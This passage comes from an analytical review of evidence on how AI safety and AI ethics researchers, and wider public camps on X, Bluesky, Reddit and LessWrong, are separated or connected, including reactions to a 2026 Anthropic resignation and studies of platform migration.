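| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Cross-field pairs are the least connected within three steps, but within five, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-field figure with the average of the two within-field figures (19.3% at five steps), which hides how loosely ethics researchers are connected to one another in the longer chains. By seven steps, the gap from that average is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

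They put more weight on a comparison with randomly assigned labels, under which 21.5% of cross-field pairs would be connected within five steps, against the 16.9% they observed. But pairs within the same field also average below 21.5%, so the divide can't be the whole explanation. Both figures are probably low because the path analysis used only pure authors. Someone who writes many papers has more co-authors and more chances to use terms from both lists, so pure authors are probably less connected than average. If every author in the analysis was pure, the definitions also ruled out any cross-field pair being one step apart.

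The evidence supports a more modest separation than a schism. Researchers tend to stay on one side much more than chance would predict, even in the paper network. Fewer than one paper in ten uses terms from both lists, and close collaboration is rarer across the fields than within them. The evidence does not support the claim that a few brokers hold the two fields together, because a few very well-connected people would dominate this network however it was divided. It is also unclear whether 0.40 is high, because Roytburg and Miller do not compare safety and ethics with any other pair of fields. Researchers in computer vision and machine translation presumably work mostly apart too.

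### What the two fields study

Co-authorship can't show whether people who work apart are working on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the contents of the papers. Their study covered 3,550 papers when it was first released in March 2026 and 3,555 after a revision in October. Its AI ethics papers come from FAccT and AIES. Much of its AI safety collection comes from a list of 35 laboratories and other organisations, along with individual researchers, so it includes many of the preprints that Roytburg and Miller left out.

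Some problems are studied almost entirely by one field. Only the ethics papers deal with racial disparity, facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, and only they use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design or judge it. Only the safety papers deal with problems such as AI systems colluding with one another, or a model's written reasoning not matching how it reached its answer. They also include most of the work on tracing a model's internal circuits.

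Other problems appear in both fields under different descriptions. When a model is given data unlike its training data, safety researchers ask how much its performance drops, and ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. Researchers in both fields worry that benchmarks are badly specified or measure the wrong thing. They also want to explain how models reach decisions, and they try to find out what people value and make systems respect it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the fields overlap most directly in this last area. It is also where the two groups could most easily duplicate each other's work.

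In the first version of the study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the text of the two fields' papers had grown more similar over time. They warned that AI-written prose could be part of the reason. Language models give papers on any subject a similar vocabulary and tone. One way to test this would be to compare ethics papers with papers in an unrelated field. If those had also grown more similar, the trend would be weak evidence that the two fields were exchanging ideas.

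Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a sharper division of subject matter. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 safety papers. Of these, 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none makes it a central topic. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focus on race, three describe racial harm in the language of safety.

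These counts probably overstate the division somewhat, because each paper was assigned to only one class even if it covered both subjects, and abstracts leave out much of what papers discuss. Still, the error would have to be very large for a subject with eight papers out of 2,182 to be a common concern. Silva and Oduro argue that the omission follows from AI safety's intellectual roots, which they connect to eugenics, and from a Western idea of humanity that excludes Black people. The counts establish the omission but do not test that explanation. The omission could also result from a division of labour, in which safety researchers leave discrimination to the field that already studies it.

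The same study shows that the fields share more venues than their separate conferences suggest. The large machine learning and language conferences carried 65.8% of the ethics papers and 97.1% of the safety papers, so an ethics researcher who attends NeurIPS can hardly avoid safety work. Safety researchers can easily avoid the three ethics conferences, including FAccT, where only 63 safety papers appeared over six years.

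Safety and ethics researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers mostly attack a model to see how it fails, while ethics researchers audit systems together with their social setting. They suggest that two complaints keep the fields apart. Ethics researchers object that unlikely catastrophes draw money and talent away from people AI already harms. Engineers object that a call for "justice" gives them nothing specific to build. Both complaints are familiar from public argument, but nobody has measured how much either one separates the fields.

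### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closest to measuring whether researchers respond to each other. They scored papers from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework. They treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

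| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Papers in compartmentalised coexistence connect ethical and safety concerns without engaging with the other field's arguments. Critical bridging papers connect the concerns and engage with those arguments, for example by using a safety technique such as reward modelling (training a model on a learned measure of what people prefer) to ask whose values a system should follow. Papers in radical confrontation reject the other field's framing. For example, one ethics paper argues that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems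 often lack.

The figure of 95.4% of papers in the disengaged mode may overstate their isolation because the scales are strict. A safety paper that studies fairness still scores 1 for engagement unless it addresses AI ethics as a field. Much of the disengaged group is also technical. About a fifth of its papers address robustness against attacks, which none of the bridging or confronting papers do, and there is little reason to discuss FAccT in a proof about adversarial examples. The figure again lacks a baseline, and most papers in any field never discuss the positions of a neighbouring one.

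The separation looks less extreme when references are counted. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field at least once. Most of these references are superficial, but they show that many of the writers know the other field exists, which is evidence against a complete epistemic bubble.

Papers in each field rarely confront the other field when they mention it, but ethics papers do so more often. Of the ethics papers that mention AI safety, 5.5% confront it, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that mention AI ethics. This fits the history of the pause letter, which drew objections mostly from AI ethics. It does not show that safety researchers are more open, because a field can also avoid confrontation by ignoring its critics.

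Outright disagreement is rare even in the 163 papers outside the disengaged mode. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model record each paper's stance on the risks and remedies it discussed. Of the 1,254 recorded stances, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions, and 1.4% contested it. If these figures are roughly right, the argument in papers is much milder than the one on social media, and it concerns priorities and framing more than whether the dangers are real.

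The language model GPT-6 Luna scored the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of them by hand as a check. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), began at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements, so the final figures are not an independent check. They did not check the recorded stances against human judgement. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that brings social science into safety research, because its meaning is still unsettled. That work is one of the most likely places to find bridging, so the study may undercount bridging.

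### Inside AI safety

Some of the apparent divide between the fields may come from how AI research is organised, and a map of one camp alone helps to check this. Thieser and a colleague, both doctoral students in social science, mapped co-authorship on 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They picked the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their choices against four expert reading lists. To keep any single large project from dominating the map, they gave each tie less weight as the author list grew. The 45 pairs in a ten-author paper, for example, together count as 15 full ties.

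Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Authors with more than one affiliation, often people who moved between universities and companies in mid-career, make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of the top quarter when ranked by how many shortest paths run through them. This supports the null models' result for Roytburg and Miller's brokers, because a few people also connect much of the network inside AI safety, where there is no ethics divide to bridge.

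The map also shows a separation by employer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities are more central because the companies' researchers write mostly with colleagues at the same company. Across the whole network, though, institutions of different kinds mix almost freely, with an assortativity of 0.087. The doctoral students compare the field to a trading zone, where universities, companies and nonprofits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

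Readers of the map objected that 200 papers were too few. One estimated that adding the papers listed by fellowship programmes, which train new safety researchers under mentors from elsewhere, would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellows may also give their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are. A collection of papers that insiders consider canonical will also tend to favour well-known authors, who tend to know each other. The map is therefore weak evidence that AI safety as a whole is so well connected. It also provides no information about the moderate and pessimistic wings, because it groups people by institution rather than by belief.

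### Whether safety ideas travel

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. One possible drawback is that other AI researchers never learn their ideas.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. It is one of the oldest and most basic arguments in AI safety. Yet 78% thought that people who do technical work on AI should worry about catastrophe, so most of these experts shared the general worry without knowing a central argument for it.

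The experts fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people cannot control. The experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field concludes that better communication should start with these concepts.

The survey can't show whether that would work. Unfamiliarity with the concepts may leave people unconcerned, but people who find the subject implausible also have little reason to learn its vocabulary, and a single survey would show the same pattern either way. A stronger test would be to teach the concepts to a random half of a group of sceptical experts and survey the whole group again later. The result fits an epistemic bubble better than an echo chamber, though these experts may also distrust the people who make the argument. The percentages are rough because there were only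 111 respondents.

### Joint work and joint venues

Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to share benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly. They also want the two fields to exchange methods. Safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model could help with the audits that ethics researchers ask for, and participatory methods could help decide which human values a system should follow. Roytburg and Miller also call for joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides.

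Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose joint doctoral programmes and shared standards of peer review, and name problems that need both fields, such as safeguards that interfere with each other. Researchers have found, for example, that methods for reducing a language model's toxic output can bias it against marginalised groups, so solving one field's problem can create one for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't want to eliminate every disagreement, because some reflect real differences in values. They accept that confrontation or separation may sometimes do more good than cooperation that weakens both positions.

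Both pairs of researchers point to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose annual conference covers both fields. The first conference took place at the OECD in Paris on 6–7 February 2025, according to ICT4Peace, which took part. The second, also in Paris, ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 and, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. The German research centre DFKI helped run a workshop there on future collaboration between disciplines. Roytburg and Miller published their study in the conference's proceedings and noted in it that the call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

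Attendance shows that people from both fields will come to the same conference, but neither study measured whether they then work together. Roytburg and Miller's data stop in 2025 and do not include IASEAI papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not examine the effect of any venue. Counting attendees' joint papers would not be enough to show the conference's effect, because researchers who attend a conference on both safety and ethics were probably already more willing than most to work across the divide. A fair comparison would also follow similar researchers who applied but did not get a place.

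## Separation on social media and forums

Accelerationists and most of the public argue about AI on X, Bluesky, Reddit and a few forums. Several researchers have studied these arguments, so this evidence concerns AI and not party politics. They recorded opinions, group membership and tone, but none of them counted the ties between camps.

### Five views on X

In a fellowship project, two researchers mapped the views of about 740 people who post about AI on X. They started from about 50 accounts they considered sources of good discussion and found others through follow ties, ranking an account higher if many well-ranked accounts followed it. A language model read up to 1,000 posts per account and scored how much the posts concerned AI. The researchers left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. They then collected about 400,000 posts written since March 2023, had a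 model summarise each person's views, and grouped the summaries.

The classification has five groups. Two resemble the moderate and pessimistic wings of AI safety. A third wants to reach human-level AI quickly by training ever larger models, and to solve safety problems along the way. Open-source advocates form a fourth. The last doubts that language models can lead to general intelligence and wants more focus on present harms.

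The result supports Bristow and colleagues' objection to dividing the debate into two camps. It does not show that five is the right number of groups, because a clustering program will divide opinions into groups even when they vary gradually. AI ethics shares a group with the sceptics. Perhaps ethicists and sceptics post similar things on X, or perhaps the people around the original 50 accounts follow few ethics scholars.

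The researchers used data on who follows whom to find people but not to compare the groups. For example, they do not report how often pessimists follow open-source advocates, although they could calculate this from their data. Their method also could not have found a camp that nobody near the starting accounts follows. It did find the sceptics and the open-source advocates, so some well-connected people elsewhere in the network probably follow them, unless the starting list already included both groups.

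### Bluesky and Truth Social

The same project compared Bluesky with Truth Social, which Donald Trump's media company runs. The researchers treated the two as stand-ins for the American left and right, since each has about two million daily users and attracted people who left Twitter for political reasons. They gathered about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social and discarded those that did not discuss AI as a technology. GPT-5 then extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts per platform and rated the attitude to AI expressed in each claim.

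Next they found 30 topics that drew many posts on both platforms. They asked GPT-5 to list where the two audiences agreed and disagreed on them, and it returned 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement. These totals are weak evidence of how far the audiences agree overall, because the researchers kept only topics that both audiences discuss, and a model asked for both kinds of point will supply both. Some of the points repeat each other, and GPT-5 sometimes took jokes literally.

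The sentiment figures are in dispute. The researchers wrote that 64% of Bluesky claims were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that, according to their own chart, 64% of Bluesky claims were *somewhat* negative and 15% *very* negative, and right-leaning Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims. The researchers agreed that the point was worth raising. They called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", said it was not rigorous enough for hard conclusions, and conceded that the Truth Social data were poor. They remained confident that Bluesky contains very little praise of AI. One of them had searched the posts by hand and struggled to find any that clearly described AI as a force for good.

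Neither version of the figures bears on contact. The comparison shows what two audiences write on separate networks, and some people may read both.

### Groups on Bluesky

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, came closer to measuring contact. They built their groups from starter packs, lists of recommended accounts that any Bluesky user can publish and others can follow with a click. They searched for packs about AI, checked them with a text classifier and by hand, and sorted them by name and description into six groups. One group opposes AI and another advocates it. The other four cover AI researchers, artists who reject AI, artists who use it, and packs with no particular stance.

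Few accounts belong to more than one group. In each activist group, between 83.7% and 90.0% of members belong to no other group. Pro-AI activists are more likely than anti-AI activists to also be in the research group (8.9% versus 3.9%) or the general group (14.3% versus 9.0%).

The method would produce this little overlap even if the camps were not isolated. Huynh and colleagues sorted the packs by stance, and a person who compiles a list of AI's opponents has no reason to add an enthusiast. Membership also reflects how other people see an account, not what its owner reads, so an anti-AI activist could follow fifty enthusiasts without appearing in any pro-AI pack.

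Follow ties would be much better evidence, and Huynh and colleagues collected them by downloading the list of accounts that each member followed or blocked. However, they analysed only the ties inside each group and left the influence of communities on one another to future work. The average anti-AI activist follows 35 of the 587 others in the group (6%), and the average pro-AI activist follows 34 of 348 (10%). Calculating homophily would also require the number of ties that lead out of each group. A starter pack also encourages people to follow everyone on it, so some of the ties inside a group may exist only because of the packs that define it.

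Huynh and colleagues did measure how the groups reacted to the same news. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Public attention peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store and the chip company Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. They counted users as engaged for a day after each post that mentioned DeepSeek, and fitted a model that epidemiologists use for infections. In this model, people start posting either because the news reaches them directly or because accounts they follow are posting. The strength of the second route is a reproduction number:

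reproduction number = (β / γ) × λ

Here β is the rate at which one engaged account draws in a follower, γ is the rate at which people stop posting, and λ measures how much the pattern of follow ties can amplify a topic. A topic can spread through follow ties alone above 1, but below 1 it needs outside news to keep going.

| Group | Members | Posted about DeepSeek | Direct reaction to the news, compared with normal | Days from news to peak | Reproduction number at peak |
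|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI activists | 349 | 19.8% | 111.7 times | 2.9 | 1.81 |
| Anti-AI activists | 588 | 16.0% | 109.6 times | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| General AI packs | 1,322 | 21.1% | 52.0 times | 1.5 | 1.43 |
| AI researchers | 1,826 | 10.7% | 18.9 times | 1.6 | 1.37 |

The two activist groups noticed the news at the same time and reacted almost equally strongly, so they share at least one source of information about AI. The pro-AI activists then kept discussing it for longer. The comparison rests on only about 69 pro-AI and 94 anti-AI activists who mentioned DeepSeek. Huynh and colleagues give no margins of error, and they warn that their model may inflate the reproduction number by different amounts in different groups. They also counted any post containing the word "DeepSeek", so they cannot say whether the activists had read one another or had only watched the same stock market crash.

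### Hostility on Reddit

On Reddit, people can create a community, called a subreddit, to defend a single position. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured how hostile such communities are. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, written between November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen of the subreddits oppose AI, four support it and two host arguments between the sides. The other four (r/OpenAI, r/ChatGPT, r/ArtificialInteligence and r/singularity) cover AI in general. After discarding deleted and very short posts, they used a language model to label the remaining 335,000 or so. A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it was likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

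In the 21 communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general communities. The gap remains when every subreddit counts equally (26.3% to 4.4%), so the largest subreddits do not explain it. Differences in toxicity between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities were not statistically significant.

The communities also differ in their targets. In the general subreddits, 67.5% of toxic posts attack AI systems or companies. In the pro-AI subreddits, 67.2% of toxic posts attack people who oppose AI, so these attacks make up almost a quarter of all posts there. In the anti-AI subreddits, 46.5% of toxic posts attack people who support or use AI, or about one in seven of all posts there. These attacks come mainly from the three largest anti-AI subreddits, while smaller ones such as r/clankers mostly insult AI itself.

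Attacks on people are a stronger sign of distrust than disagreement about technology is. But Zhang and colleagues analysed posts without the comments under them, so their results show how members talk about their opponents, mostly among allies, rather than how they talk to them. The exception is the two mixed subreddits, where both sides post. Toxic posts there attack each side about equally often, and the toxicity rate of 24.7% is no higher than elsewhere in the conflict. There is therefore no sign that sharing a space made people ruder, although nearly all of these posts come from r/aiwars.

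The toxicity labels are reasonably good. In a sample labelled by three people, 73% of the posts the model flagged as toxic were toxic, and it flagged 79% of all the toxic posts. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these errors and the gap remained. They also excluded posts marked as removed, so strict moderation may make a community look politer than its members are.

Much of this conflict is about generated art, not AI risk. Five subreddits named after art or artists account for 37% of the posts from the communities devoted to the conflict, while r/AIDangers accounts for 2%. One of the five, r/DefendingAIArt, accounts for 94% of the pro-AI posts. Monthly posts more than doubled around March 2025, when ChatGPT users began generating pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The 30% toxicity rate therefore does not show how toxic AI risk camps are toward one another.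 Reddit users probably argue about catastrophe more in subreddits like r/singularity, which belongs to the group with a rate of 4.4%, but nobody has measured posts about AI risk separately.

The conflict has grown much more in volume than in toxicity. The 21 communities produced 124 usable posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. Their toxicity rate rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and has hardly changed since, even during the Ghibli dispute.

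### Leaving a forum that seems too sceptical

Zhang and colleagues treat r/singularity as neutral ground, but some enthusiasts considered it so sceptical that they started r/accelerate. Such a split can lead to further departures, because when the most optimistic members leave a forum, the average opinion there becomes more sceptical and the next most optimistic members have more reason to leave. No study has checked whether this happened to r/singularity. r/accelerate is not among the 25 subreddits that Zhang and colleagues examined, and its members may still read the forums they left.

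The subreddit r/accelerate was founded to get away from sceptics, but it has taken up one of their concerns. Its moderators had banned more than 100 users with AI delusions by the time 404 Media reported on the problem. One moderator blamed the chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery) that strengthen unstable personalities. The moderators seem to have learned this from their own members' posts rather than from critics.

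### Change inside LessWrong

Posts on LessWrong show how one camp's discussion changes over a longer period. A research team analysed 884 posts there about AI risk and alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), written in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. From close reading, the team distinguished "abstract" posts, which reason about future superintelligence, from "tangible" ones about present misuse, such as using a chatbot to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind and had a program decide which set each post resembled more. The program matched the team's agreed judgement on 85% of 40 test posts.

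The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards. The team think this overstates the change because many posts mix the two kinds, but they still found a shift when they scored posts on a sliding scale. A smaller shift followed GPT-4's release in March 2023, but it was not statistically significant when they kept only the clearest cases.

The forum's discussion therefore changed in response to outside events. This does not show that other camps influenced it, because misuse has long been a concern in AI safety, and the team had no category for the discrimination and exploitation that AI ethics studies. The rise in tangible posts also does not show that individuals changed their minds, since newcomers who arrived after ChatGPT could have written many of them.

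The team also concluded that LessWrong had not split into two groups, on the grounds that 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds. That figure cannot cover all of the roughly 450 authors, because at most 349 posts (39.5% of 884) were tangible, so more than a fifth of the authors cannot have written one. The true share is probably far lower, since the average author wrote only two posts. Perhaps the team counted only frequent authors. When they restricted the analysis to the most clear-cut posts, the overlap fell to 2.3%, but so few posts remained that hardly anyone could have written one of each kind. A better test would be who comments on whose posts, which the team could examine using the 12,768 comments they had collected.

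### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One widely read warning provides a rough test of whether claims from one camp reach the others. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and Zeteo, a left-leaning news outlet, quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

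Colleagues in AI safety supported Coxon at once. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

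The warning soon spread well beyond that camp. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, though fewer people than that saw it, because X counts repeat views. Lichtenberg compares the view count with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Being on X helped the post spread, because the people who make AI news also discuss it there, often before the press covers it, as Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* describes.

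Among the sceptics, Gary Marcus gave the most careful answer. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he rejected the prediction and complained that "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. But he accepted some of what Coxon said and thought him well placed to report what people inside the companies believe. He also defended Coxon against people, "apparently on the right", who had spread falsehoods about his career and called him a Democratic operative. Marcus's reply counts as exchange and not just contact because it addressed the claim itself. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* then directed readers of an earlier post about the dangers to his reply.

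Some basic facts became distorted as the story spread. According to the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon had worked at "the lab" for three years, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

Other critics questioned the motives behind the warning. Coxon had expected this and wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." Eight days later, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are telling investors how important their work is, and that the fantasy distracts from the damage AI already does. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls the idea of extinction by AI a story that the AI industry has imposed. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), published the same day as Seymour's article, reported that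 Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, had suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

Seymour writes for a socialist magazine and Sacks belongs to the Trump movement, yet both took the warning as serving the AI companies. This is close to the evidential preemption that Nguyen describes. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, which counts against the simplest version of their explanation. But a company could still profit from a sincere warning, and Seymour's argument is more about the industry than about one man. Nobody has asked Seymour's or Sacks's audience whether distrust made them dismiss Coxon, so it is unclear whether either audience is an echo chamber.

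Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, disagreed for another reason. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he thought markets, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the harms, and he spoke of a "doom loop". He was hardly neutral about an Anthropic researcher, because the Pentagon was then in a legal dispute with the company and was moving its classified work to other suppliers.

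The episode is strong evidence that the camps can hear one another. Within about a week, people in AI safety, sceptics, socialists and allies of the president had all responded to the same warning. But it may be unrepresentative, since people chose to write about it because it had spread so widely. Sharma's warning seven months earlier, which got about 1% of the views, was probably more typical. The attention also doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. Lichtenberg suggests that part of the attention was an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, whether or not it is true.

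### Whether concern follows party lines

Politicians divided only partly along party lines. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the Democrat Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Among Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

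The clearest opposition to new rules came from the top of the Republican Party. Its House leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and Hallas (2026) writes in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump had "largely waved aside AI concerns as fearmongering". Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, so calling for urgent action also meant criticizing their record. Several Democrats presented AI as an issue they would address if they won the coming elections. Statements made two months before a vote are therefore weak evidence of what either party's supporters think.

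Polls can show more about voters, but the recent ones are mainly about data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents did not think it good to build them rapidly. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found at least 71% against having one nearby. Lichtenberg gives no breakdown by party, but if the public leans about equally to each party and 71% are opposed, then even if everyone on one side is opposed, at least 42% of the other side must be too. Governors of both parties have acted accordingly. In the summer of 2026, the Republican Greg Abbott in Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict construction.

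Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of concern about AI risk because it may reflect worry about electricity bills, which 77% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos survey reported. Zhang and colleagues cite a closer measure, a survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. But the overall figure doesn't show whether both parties are equally worried or one is more worried than the other. To find out whether fear of catastrophe follows party lines, pollsters would have to ask about catastrophe directly and report the answers by party.

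## How moving between platforms sorts the camps

A platform can become one-sided without anyone changing their mind if people on one side leave. Platform sorting is the process by which people end up on platforms where most users share their views. It tends to start with a shock, such as a new owner or a ban. Some kinds of users leave more readily than others, their contacts copy them, and those who move rebuild their networks from others who moved, which changes the population of both platforms. Researchers have measured these steps among academics and people who post about American politics. The evidence on AI developers and their critics comes from journalists and participants, so applying the steps to the AI camps requires inference.

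### Who left Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. To find out who left for Bluesky, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026) compared 276,431 academics on Twitter with all 16.7 million Bluesky accounts they could collect up to December 2024 in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*. Only 53% of the academics they matched used the same handle on both platforms, so they trained a language model to judge whether two profiles belonged to the same person. They found that 18% of the academics had joined Bluesky. A manual search for 1,500 of the academics found 267 (17.8%) there, which suggests the figure is about right.

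Several shocks brought waves of academics to Bluesky. The largest wave came in the nine days from 6 November 2024, after the US presidential election, when 6,077 joined, about 12% of all the academics who ever did. Smaller waves came when Twitter limited how much people could read, when its leadership talked of charging every user, when Bluesky opened to the public, and when Brazil suspended X. But 84% of the academics joined outside these five periods, so the shocks explain only part of the movement.

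Academics joined Bluesky at very different rates depending on their field. The share was 15.7% in engineering and computer science, 26.8% in the social sciences and 31.3% in the arts and humanities. Medicine had the lowest rate, at 13.3%. The raw gap between the social sciences and engineering and computer science combined is 11 percentage points, but some of it reflects other differences between the fields. When Quelle and colleagues held country, gender, Twitter activity and topics of conversation constant, computer scientists were about 4 points less likely to join than social scientists. AI safety draws heavily on computer science and AI ethics draws more on the social sciences, arts and humanities, so a larger share of the ethics camp may have moved.

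Academics who had posted about AI were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to join than similar academics who had not. Only posts about Twitter itself (5.2 points) and affirmative action (also 4.7) had as strong an association, and no non-political topic, such as cooking or pets, exceeded 2.2. This is the closest the study comes to measuring AI risk discourse, but it doesn't show which camp the people who moved belonged to. One use of "machine learning" was enough to count, whatever the writer thought of the technology, so an engineer announcing a paper and a critic of facial recognition were counted alike. The posts also came from an archive downloaded in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release.

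Heavy Twitter users were more likely to move than light users, although they had the most to lose. Those who joined Bluesky while it still required an invitation had 59% more followers than later arrivals and had written 62% more posts, so others were more likely to notice their absence.

### Copying colleagues

When connected people join a platform at about the same time, they may be copying each other, or they may be similar people reacting to the same news. Quelle and colleagues separated the two using a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some people but not others who are comparable. On 30 August 2024, a Brazilian court order cut off access to X nationwide. About 7% of the 4,021 Brazilian academics in the sample joined Bluesky over the next 30 days, compared with 0.37% across the whole network.

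Academics outside Brazil could still use X after the ban, so the useful comparison is between those who followed Brazilian colleagues and those who did not. Before the ban, the two groups had been joining Bluesky at similar rates. Afterwards, those who followed at least four Brazilians became over 7% more likely to join than those who followed none, and two thirds of the increase came in the first week. This is good evidence that personal ties influenced who joined, though the effect is modest, since joining was rare in that month. It does not prove that people were imitating their colleagues, because the ban had silenced the Brazilians on X and some academics elsewhere may have joined Bluesky simply to keep reading them.

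Quelle and colleagues also used a second method, which covered the whole period. Each day, they paired academics whose contact had just moved with similar academics whose contacts had not. The chance of joining the new platform more than doubled on the day after a contact's move and returned to normal within a week. The effect was strongest between people who followed each other. Without the matching, it would have looked far larger. Among people with three or more contacts who had recently moved, up to 93% of the apparent influence came from similarity between contacts.

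The study's title refers to simple contagion, in which every contact who moves adds separately to a person's chance of moving:

chance of joining on a given day = 1 − (1 − β)^m

Here m is the number of contacts who have already moved, and β is the chance that each one brings the person along. If β is 1%, ten such contacts give a 9.6% chance. In complex contagion, by contrast, people wait until a certain share of their contacts has moved. Someone who follows 200 people and has a threshold of 15% would stay until 30 of them had moved.

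Quelle and colleagues simulated both processes, trained a program to recognise them, and applied it to the real moves. It classed 63.6% as simple contagion, 31.8% as reactions to a shock and 3.6% as complex contagion. These shares are approximate, because the program scored 0.70 out of a possible 1 on the simulated moves. In a separate test, well-connected academics tended to join earlier, which also suggests simple contagion, although they may also have been keener to leave.

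For the AI camps, this would mean that nobody has to organise a departure. One respected colleague's move would be enough to start others moving, especially among people who post a lot about politics. Simple contagion accounted for 72% of moves in that group, compared with 50% among those who posted least about politics. If most of a researcher's contacts belong to her own camp, as the co-authorship studies suggest, moves will spread mainly inside the camp.

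### Rebuilding a network

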